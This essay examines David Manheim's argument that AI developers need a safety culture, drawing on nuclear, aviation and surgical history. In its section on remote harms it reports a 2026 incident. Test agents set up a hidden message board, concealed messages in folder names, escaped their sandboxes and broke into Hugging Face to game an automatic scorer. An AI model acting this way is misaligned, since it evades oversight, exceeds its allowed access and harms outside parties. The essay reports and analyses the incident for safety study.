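# David Manheim on building a safety culture in AI companies

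## What is safety culture, and why does Manheim think AI companies need it?

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that lead people in an organisation to put safety ahead of competing goals, such as finishing on time or making money. The idea developed in nuclear power and spread to aviation, medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people. In the 2020s several researchers began to argue that companies that train advanced AI models need it too.

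David Manheim founded and directs the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit, where he works mostly on AI policy and standards (ALTER, 2026). He posted the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI: Perspectives and Challenges* on the working-paper repository SSRN on 26 June 2023. In it, he argues that audits, standards and risk analysis are effective in organisations that care about safety. He concludes that AI developers should learn from industries that have built a safety culture, though he expects this to be hard.

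### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988 and 1991, according to IAEA (1998). The group wanted to explain how ignorance of the risks, and a failure to act properly on them, had contributed to the accident. In 1992 it blamed a "deficient safety culture" both at the plant and in the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated reactors, as the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts. Manheim puts the formative moment somewhat earlier, in the reforms after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

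The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the term in 1989, after finding inattentive operators and unprofessional conduct in control rooms, and told plant managers that they had a duty to foster a safety culture. In 2011 it formally defined safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals". The IAEA's definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". The American wording is more useful for judging a company because it mentions competing goals, and a commitment to safety is hard to tell apart from no commitment if the company has never given up anything for it. An airline, for example, can be perfectly safe only by not flying, as the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards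 in Commercial Aviation* (2024) points out, but it has to make a profit to survive.

### What it consists of

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided organisational culture into three levels. One level, artifacts, consists of the things a visitor could see, from the dress code to the way the organisation rewards people. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) described one such artifact, bonuses for staff who had submitted a document about a hazard that later came to light.

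The next level down from artifacts is stated values, which include mission statements, written policies and public promises. These can be false. TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had committed on paper to a nuclear safety culture before the 2011 accident. The National Research Council notes that TEPCO also admitted to falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998.

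The deepest level consists of underlying assumptions, which members of the organisation take so much for granted that they seldom state them. One systems engineer in the 2022 interviews complained that other engineers might keep details from a safety team because they thought the team was not "technical enough". No policy would state that rule, but it can still determine what the safety team sees. In Japan, officials, the nuclear industry and its regulators all assumed that nuclear power was completely safe. According to the National Research Council, this "safety myth" stifled honest discussion of the risks. Artifacts are the easiest level to change, and assumptions are the hardest. An AI developer can publish a safety policy quickly, but an outsider who reads it learns something about the company's stated values and very little about its assumptions.

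James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, was more interested in what a safe organisation has and does. In a 1997 account that has shaped the thinking of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Reason described an organisation that stays informed about its own dangers, and split its culture into four parts:

- A reporting culture, in which people speak up about errors and problems. An American nuclear plant can log more than 100 problems in a single day, most of them minor.
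- A just culture, meaning a rule that people who report honest mistakes are not punished for them. A mechanic who admits to having skipped a step by accident keeps the job, and the next mechanic hears about it.
- A flexible culture, in which the organisation changes a procedure that helps to cause errors. If crews keep misreading the same checklist, somebody rewrites the checklist.
- A learning culture, which puts the reports to use. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, collects events from plants at home and abroad, publishes the lessons and, where it sees fit, requires its members to act on them.

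An organisation can have some of these and lack others. In autumn 2023 the FAA's Office of Aviation Safety surveyed its own staff, and its officials used Reason's scheme to interpret the answers for the National Academies. They found the reporting and just cultures strong, as employees did not fear retribution for speaking up. Learning was weaker, since leaders did not explain their decisions well enough and lessons did not spread. The officials were unsure about flexibility because the office works under rules that derive from legislation. Only 37% of staff replied, compared with 70% or more in the nuclear regulator's periodic surveys. People who are afraid to speak up are presumably also the most likely to skip a survey, so the reporting culture may be weaker than the results suggest.

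### Manheim's argument

In the summary that Manheim published with the preprint, the case for safety culture in AI runs in three steps.

1. Where people do not care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking: the organisation meets the letter of a requirement without reducing the risk that the requirement was meant to reduce. Companies that do not care avoid regulation or make it useless. Manheim's examples are fraudulent companies that undergo audits and car makers that cheat on emissions tests.
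2. Where people do care, audits (structured checks of a system or company that report what is true of it), standards and tools for analysing risk can help them become safe.
3. Culture can transform a whole industry. Once companies share a norm of trying to be safe, it becomes easier to notice the ones that are not trying, and to discourage them.

The emissions example shows how a company can pass a test that no longer measures what it was meant to measure. Regulators want cars that pollute little on the road, but they cannot follow every car, so they run a few on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds and measure the exhaust. The result is a fair guide to emissions on the road as long as the manufacturer wants a clean car, because a cleaner engine also passes the test. Volkswagen wanted the certificate, and its software recognised the test from clues such as the position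 of the steering wheel and ran the full emissions controls only then. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they were no longer evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road. A stricter laboratory limit would have done little good, since the cars could have met it by the same method.

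An AI developer that tuned a model to the known questions of a safety test would be doing much the same thing. Box-ticking can also happen without fraud. One consultant interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* complained that some organisations carried out hazard analyses mainly to placate newer employees. The complaint describes an ordinary failure, in which the analysis is real but nobody intends to act on it. Manheim's more recent work on international standards addresses another. ALTER supports a draft standard on human oversight of AI partly because it makes clear that a company cannot meet the requirement by assigning someone who is only notionally "in the loop".

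The third step relies on a mechanism that also appears in work on incident reporting. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers share safety information with governments and with one another, and they quote Manheim's preprint in support: "reporting builds a norm of admitting mistakes, noticing them, and sharing lessons learned". If every developer reports its near misses, a developer that reports none will be expected to explain why. This works only if most of the industry already reports, because one developer's silence doesn't stand out when nobody else reports either.

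### How much does the argument claim?

Manheim could mean that safety measures are worthless without a safety culture, or that they do some good anywhere but much more where people care. The weaker reading requires an audit to have some value even in a company where nobody cares about the result. Calling culture a multiplier doesn't capture this reading, because a multiplier of zero would make the audit worthless.

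The two readings imply different government policies. If the strong reading is right, forcing audits on AI developers that are indifferent to safety is a waste of time, and the culture has to come first. If the weaker reading is right, the government should require audits now and work on the culture meanwhile, but expect the audits to achieve less than they would at a company with a better safety culture.

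Manheim's wording mostly supports the weaker reading. Manheim writes that "most" measures turn into box-ticking and that audits are "most useful" once a company has made safety culture a priority, which leaves them some use before then. Manheim even suggests that, in the near term, audits could make the absence of safety culture plain to everyone. The phrase Kolt and colleagues quote also supports the weaker reading, because it describes a measure, reporting, that comes first and builds the norm. The remark that uncaring companies render regulation useless supports the stronger reading, but Volkswagen is a poor example of that. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, and regulators pursued the discrepancy. Better measurement, backed by a regulator, ended the scheme without anyone at Volkswagen having to start caring first,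 although only after years of sales.

The nuclear bodies that developed the concept also hold the weaker view, that safeguards alone are insufficient but not worthless. In the foreword to IAEA (2002), Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, called engineered safeguards and formal management systems essential, and the commitment of the workforce equally important. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, draws a similar lesson from Chernobyl in *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), which says that technical and procedural safeguards "alone are insufficient".

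The argument is still circular, because building a safety culture requires people who already care about safety. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA, a hazard analysis method that traces how unsafe decisions arise across an organisation as well as in its machines, to the development of AI products. One of its case studies found that a product could end up with a poor safety filter because an analyst might lack the time before launch to review the dataset and set safety requirements. The paper concludes that the method could help to build a safety culture, but that a company will adopt it only if it already values safety and will pay for the work. Manheim's second step has the same problem, since the tools help people who care. The circularity can be overcome if a little concern is enough to get started, with a few people introducing a practice that leads more people to care. But that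 initial concern must come from somewhere, and no audit or standard supplies it by itself.

A company also cannot buy a safety culture as one more tool. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that can be installed. According to the paper, culture does not itself perform safety actions but determines which actions people regard as open to them, such as whether a junior pilot may override a senior one when safety demands it. This fits well with the first step of Manheim's argument, since two companies could have the same written right to halt a launch but employees might dare to use it at only one of them.

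### Who else was arguing this

Before Manheim, Dobbe (2022) wanted organisations that work with AI to build a strong safety culture, with a just culture as part of it. His paper, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drew seven lessons for AI from system safety, an engineering field that Nancy Leveson helped to found. The field treats accidents as failures of whole systems, including people and management.

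In the same month as Manheim's preprint, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) described ideal AI developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Cautious researchers and executives would run them, safety-critical decisions would require structured and accountable deliberation, and executives would avoid wishful thinking. There would also be very few notable small failures, which they take as a sign of a strong culture. But according to Reason, a company with a good reporting culture learns of many small failures, as the nuclear plants do with their hundred entries a day. A company that knows of none may only have stopped hearing about them.

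Manheim shares this goal but is much less confident about how to reach it. Most of the summary's points about culture are obstacles. For example, people in AI disagree about the risks, and cultures are hard to change once they have formed. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, suggests that Manheim was not alone in this worry. Evidence from aviation, one of the industries that AI developers are supposed to imitate, also supports it. In a review for the FAA of research on improving safety culture, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington report that many attempts to change it fail because they lack evidence-based strategies.

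## Do aviation, nuclear power and healthcare support the lesson?

Manheim's premise is that aviation, nuclear power and healthcare became safer partly because their culture changed. The record mostly supports this, but culture seldom changed alone. In nuclear power and aviation, it changed after accidents, along with training, equipment and regulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from culture. Better evidence comes from cases where organisations with different cultures adopted the same safety measure.

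### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room went off when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it had moved, so the operators believed it was shut. Because of other misleading readings, they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and there were no known deaths. According to the National Academies' *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, the utility took 2 hours and 50 minutes to declare an emergency. It called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 20 minutes later, but the regulator's switchboard had not yet opened for the day.

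A valve of this kind had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that the operators had made serious mistakes, but blamed many of them on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It attributed these problems to a regulator and an industry that had come to believe their plants were safe enough, and it called above all for a change of attitude. The NRC's own inquiry reached a similar conclusion. *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (Alexander, 2004)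 quotes its finding that the main deficiencies were "not hardware problems, they are management problems".

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further and interprets the accident as normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safe practice because it has not yet led to disaster. For years, staff had improvised workarounds for minor anomalies, and these became standard practice. The better-known interpretation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that reactors are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that some accidents will happen whatever the staff's attitudes. The two interpretations are compatible, but if Perrow is right, a better culture can prevent fewer accidents than the reformers hoped.

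### What the industry changed

The NRC expanded its small resident inspector programme to place inspectors permanently at every commercial plant. It also began to oversee operator training and control-room design, which it had largely ignored. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the same year as the accident, partly to head off stricter rules.

INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies' plants, watch people work and grade what they see. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives when they meet, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the system *Hostages of Each Other*, because a second accident at any plant would have threatened every company. This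 is an example of the third step of Manheim's argument, in which a shared norm exposes the companies that fall short and gives the others a reason to press them.

Peer pressure had limits, though. By Rees's account, INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner's board didn't take the criticism seriously until the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the shutdown. INPO then told the board that management was to blame, and the top executives left.

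### Did the lesson last, and did it spread?

In his manuscript, Manheim calls the response to Three Mile Island a "prototype for how safety culture can be developed in an industry". A reader of the summary objected that the two worst reactor accidents, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, came later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists both at level 7 on the international scale of nuclear events and Three Mile Island at level 5. The reader suspected that the industry had adopted minimum safety criteria instead of a safety culture.

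Neither accident happened under an American operator or regulator, so the objection doesn't show that the American reforms failed. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, whereas Congress had separated regulation from promotion in the United States in 1974. The accidents are better evidence that the safety culture spread poorly to other countries. INPO traces Chernobyl to many of the weaknesses behind Three Mile Island. The National Research Council reports that Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry into Fukushima, blamed a mindset that had let the industry avoid learning from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A change of culture among one country's AI developers might spread just as poorly.

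Manheim replied by pointing to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, which describes an American safety culture that rose and then declined. The article traces that culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge the industry. Stricter regulation followed the accident, and a 1995 study cited in the article found that it had eliminated more than 90% of the profits owners could expect from their existing plants. After the 1994 elections, Congress moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and by the late 1990s the agency was issuing far fewer fines.

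The Nation is a left-wing magazine, and its article blames Republicans for the decline. The reply still answers the objection, but it also weakens Manheim's argument somewhat. If safety improved when regulation tightened and declined when it loosened, companies may have been responding to the regulator more than to any values of their own. The decline also began well before 1994. John Ahearne, an NRC commissioner in the years around the accident, estimated in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* that the accident's impact had halved about every two years.

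Davis-Besse, the plant with the 1977 near miss, provides some evidence for the decline. In 2002 workers repairing cracked nozzles there found that corrosion had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick still held the coolant in. The NRC had let the plant run until mid-February despite strong signs that the plant was breaking the rules. According to the National Research Council, the agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had informally come to demand absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant. Davis-Besse kept running, although Manheim's summary describes airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals as places where everything will stop if there is a safety problem.

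The discovery prompted the NRC to give culture more weight in its inspections from 2006. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), which covered 15 years of data, reported that this oversight was highly effective at plants already in serious trouble but less successful at getting other plants to act before their performance declined. One reason may be that the early signs are hard to see from outside. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) describes plant workers who told inspectors they were reluctant to report problems to management, and some who alleged retaliation.

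### Do plants with better cultures perform better?

For years the nuclear industry assumed that the lesson was true. Alexander points out that the 1991 international guidance assumed good attitudes would produce visible results but offered no evidence. An early NRC review found better evidence for this in chemical plants than in nuclear ones.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested the link directly. In summer 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation, and got 2,876 usable replies. Respondents rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether nuclear safety took priority over production goals at their site. The researchers kept 60 of the statements, averaged the scores for each site and compared them with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011.

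Sites that scored higher on the safety culture survey had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the next, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and performance, 13 were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so survey scores account for about 7% to 20% of the variation between sites on those measures. Workplace injury rate was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year, although studies in other industries have found such a link.

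This is decent evidence that the survey measures something real, but it doesn't show that culture caused the better performance. Staff at a plant that had already had a bad spring might well have rated its culture lower as a result, and the links with the following year's results were less consistent. Several of the performance measures also depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who may have noticed the same things as the staff. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, and both organisations had promoted safety culture for decades.

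### Aviation and the confession that costs nothing

Aviation's best-known contribution is a way to get people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

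In 1976 the FAA and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes. The FAA waives its penalty for people who report within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. Reporters therefore risk very little, and the industry learns about errors that would otherwise be known only to the people involved. Nobody knows how many crashes this has prevented, because simulators, collision warnings and more reliable engines arrived in the same decades.

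Boeing was part of this industry when it designed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down based on a single sensor's readings. When those readings were false, the pilots had to counteract a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who approved design work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to results published by a US House committee in 2020. Dobbe concludes that Boeing's own culture led to unsafe design choices despite the wider industry's emphasis on safety.

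The two cases are consistent because they involve different kinds of problems. The reporting system protects pilots who admit to mistakes made during a flight. An engineer who raises doubts about a design may delay a product that the company badly wants to sell. Most of the riskiest choices at AI developers involve similar commercial pressure, so copying aviation's reporting system would fail to address many of them.

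In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that requires the FAA to monitor safety culture in its own offices and at the companies it regulates. FAA researchers have since given inspectors a way to record concerns about culture during routine visits, and they survey the agency's staff every year. The FAA then needed to know how to respond when an assessment found a problem.

### Which interventions work?

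*A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) covers studies published since 2001 from aviation, railways, factories and hospitals. Successful programmes tended to combine several methods, involve employees in the design and have visible support from leaders. They were also adapted to the workplace.

The most striking result comes from a unit of the Union Pacific railroad, where risky behaviour fell by 80%, and derailments and other incidents by 81%. Workers there watched one another work, gave feedback, and joined managers in tracing the causes of risky behaviour, all without punishment. A similar programme at Amtrak failed. It had left supervisors and managers off its steering committee, and workers were unsure who was in charge.

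In Zohar (2002), a smaller study with a control group, supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. The share of their conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to 58%, and the use of earplugs rose from 25% to 73%. Both gains were still there five months later. Injuries fell in the group that got the feedback and rose in the control group. Workers' views of how much safety mattered also improved, which is encouraging for building a culture through practices. But more senior managers also kept telling the supervisors that safety was a high priority, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

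Nielsen and colleagues (2006) come closest to testing Manheim's first two steps. Two industrial plants introduced the same scheme requiring workers to report near misses and minor incidents as well as serious ones. Only the plant with strongly committed leaders improved. Its workers reported more near misses, and fewer of them had injuries that kept them off work. With only two plants, though, the difference could have had causes other than the leaders' commitment.

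Efforts to improve safety can also backfire. At three Swedish construction sites, researchers taught staff to hold structured meetings before work began. Workers' ratings of the safety climate then fell, while ratings at comparison sites rose. Pousette and Törner (2016), who ran the trial, suspected that workers saw the meetings as a drive to raise efficiency. Two of the three sites had also recently gone through layoffs and changes of management.

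Beckel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Many of the studies had no control group or objective measure of the outcome, few assigned people to groups at random or followed them for long, and journals prefer to publish successes. They organised their findings under ten traits of a good safety culture and found no interventions for two of them, a questioning attitude and decision-making. These two may be the most important, since they were the factors that correlated most often with how well plants performed in the nuclear survey.

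### Checklists in surgery

Hospitals have borrowed heavily from aviation, and research on them supports Reason's point that a good reporting culture reveals more failures. Leroy and colleagues (2012) found that nursing teams that felt safe to speak up reported more treatment errors. Teams that felt safe to speak up and also gave safety a high priority reported far fewer.

Other researchers' studies of hospitals also offer a test of Manheim's claim about box-ticking. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and having team members introduce themselves by name. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tried it in eight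 hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. Ontario later pushed all its hospitals to use a checklist and made them report publicly how often they did. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
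|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 volunteers | 101 under a provincial policy |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, though it could have missed a modest benefit.

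Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely explanation for its result was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but such reports can be unreliable. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. On average, the teams carried out 4 of its 13 steps.

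There are other explanations. The 2009 study had no control group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were counting complications. Deaths fell most clearly in the poorer hospitals, where there was more room to improve, and Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the eight hospitals. Three months may also be too short for a team to learn a new way of working. But the checklist itself probably does work when hospitals introduce it carefully. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which Norwegian surgical departments began using it, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

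South Carolina later invited its hospitals to join a programme that coached surgical teams in using the checklist. In the 14 hospitals that finished it, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while in the state's other hospitals it rose slightly. This is what we would expect if Manheim is right. But the hospitals that volunteered and finished were probably the ones that already cared most about safety, and they might have improved without the checklist.

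## What stands in the way at AI companies?

In 2023, Manheim gave several reasons to expect that a safety culture would be hard to build at AI companies, and they come down to six obstacles. One is that AI developers, unlike surgical teams, pilots and reactor operators, mostly do not work with dangers they can all name. Some of the obstacles have weakened since then, largely because AI systems have begun to cause serious incidents inside the companies that build them.

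### No agreement about the risks

A safety culture usually requires people to agree on what they are trying to prevent. An airline's mechanics, pilots and executives all want to avoid a crash, so nobody has to argue that a missing bolt matters. At an AI developer, one engineer may worry about models that help terrorists make a pathogen, and another about models that escape human control. A colleague who regards both risks as science fiction will see the rules meant to prevent them as a waste of time.

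Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hoped that measuring its models' capabilities would settle some of this. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of capability at which stricter safeguards would apply, and the company expected that reaching one would help persuade other developers and governments of the danger. Anthropic (2026) conceded that this mostly did not happen. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This makes the danger harder to measure than the hole in the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse.

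Agreement grew in the summer of 2026. More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter circulated among staff at the leading developers, which warned that the world lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately. The AI Daily Brief lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. But people can support a slower pace for different reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke more mildly of giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities. The two might well disagree about when to stop a particular project, so I think this obstacle remains, though it is smaller than it was in 2023.

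### Harms that fall on someone else

People pay more attention to a risk when they are constantly exposed to it or could suffer from it themselves. A pilot who misses the runway could die in the crash. A surgeon who makes a mistake is in no physical danger, but has to face the patient or the family. Manheim argued that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible, so little in staff's daily work reminds them of these risks.

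In July 2026 OpenAI's staff got a reminder. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to training runs two months earlier:

- On 12 May an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, left a note for other agents in a shared system for installing software. The system became an improvised message board, and by 26 May an agent had also used it to reach the internet.
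- In late May an internal team noticed some of this activity. The leaders who handled the next problem did not know about the message board.
- On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the system. Security staff closed the hole they knew about and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, with messages hidden in the names of folders.
- From 10 to 13 July agents used leaked login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
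- Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its agents were responsible.

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, examined the week of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already get the answers to the exercises by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

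The incident provides part of the missing reminder. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI was among those harmed, since its agents also took control of one of its own research clusters. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. But nobody died, and memories fade even after worse accidents, as John Ahearne's estimate for Three Mile Island suggests. And although the incident taught staff about agents that escape from a test, the harm that a released model might do to strangers is still as remote from their working lives as before.

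After the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors had not covered the ExploitGym tests, and OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

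When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which resembles what Manheim admires in airlines. New rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

It is less clear that the incident changed the culture. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), since an unreleased model called Astra had separately led to concerns about cyberattacks. Most of the changes are also to what Schein called artifacts, the level of culture he thought easiest to change. Better escalation rules will help only if employees use them, and the failure in late May was partly human. Some employees saw a warning sign, but the people who needed that information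 did not understand what it meant.

### Risks that checklists do not fit

Most safety cultures depend on routinization, the repeated practices that keep safety in people's minds. A surgical checklist makes sense because the same few errors threaten every operation, and a pilot can rehearse an engine failure because engines fail in known ways. Manheim argued that most AI risks are poorly suited to such routines, so developers need another way to reinforce a safety culture.

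The July incident partly supports this. Nobody would have thought to include messages hidden in folder names on a checklist. When staff closed one route, the agents found another. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

But developers now have current hazards to practise on, which they mostly lacked in 2023. A company can run drills for an alert that gives staff half an hour to decide what to do. METR wants developers to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious, which would give them something like a nuclear plant's daily problem reports. Such routines might keep people alert to familiar failures, but they could also make people overconfident about unfamiliar ones. There is no good evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

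### Openness and speed

Manheim traced the culture of AI to academia and start-ups. Academic researchers bring a norm of openness and seldom consider the risks of their own work, and start-ups generally want to "move fast and break things". These habits are hard to change once formed. American nuclear reactor operators, by contrast, join an industry in which inspectors and colleagues from other plants have checked how people work for more than four decades.

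The norm of openness has weakened. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says AI development is so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to check companies' safety claims. The weakening of this norm suggests that a company's culture can change quite fast when the change suits it commercially, which is not very encouraging for a change that would cost it money. Secrecy may reduce risk when it keeps a dangerous technique private, but it also stops developers from learning from each other's failures.

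In August, OpenAI was fairly open about failures. It published a 37-page technical report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the agents' prompt and that Hugging Face's report contained more technical evidence.

The preference for speed has been more persistent. After the July outage, OpenAI restarted its tests within days, before it understood what the message board meant for containment. Changing a habit like this may take longer than the developers have. A LessWrong post on "carefully bootstrapped alignment", a plan to use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, described an Iowa hospital group that spent eight years reducing its rate of serious safety events. The post also mentioned acquaintances who expected human-level AI in less than eight years.

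### Profit ahead of safety

Manheim argues that AI companies, unlike the older industries, do not put safety ahead of profit. Boeing and Davis-Besse show that the older industries do not always do so either, but a difference remains. A regulator can ground an aircraft type at every airline at once, so no airline loses customers to a rival that keeps flying it, whereas an AI developer that stops alone gives its competitors time to overtake it.

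People inside the companies have complained about this for years. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), resigned and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that seem to conflict. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds nonbinding public safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review.

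Anthropic gave three reasons. The evidence about dangerous capabilities was too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the commitment by defining the later safeguards loosely, but thought that would go against the policy's intent. Semafor gave a less flattering account, in which Anthropic eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

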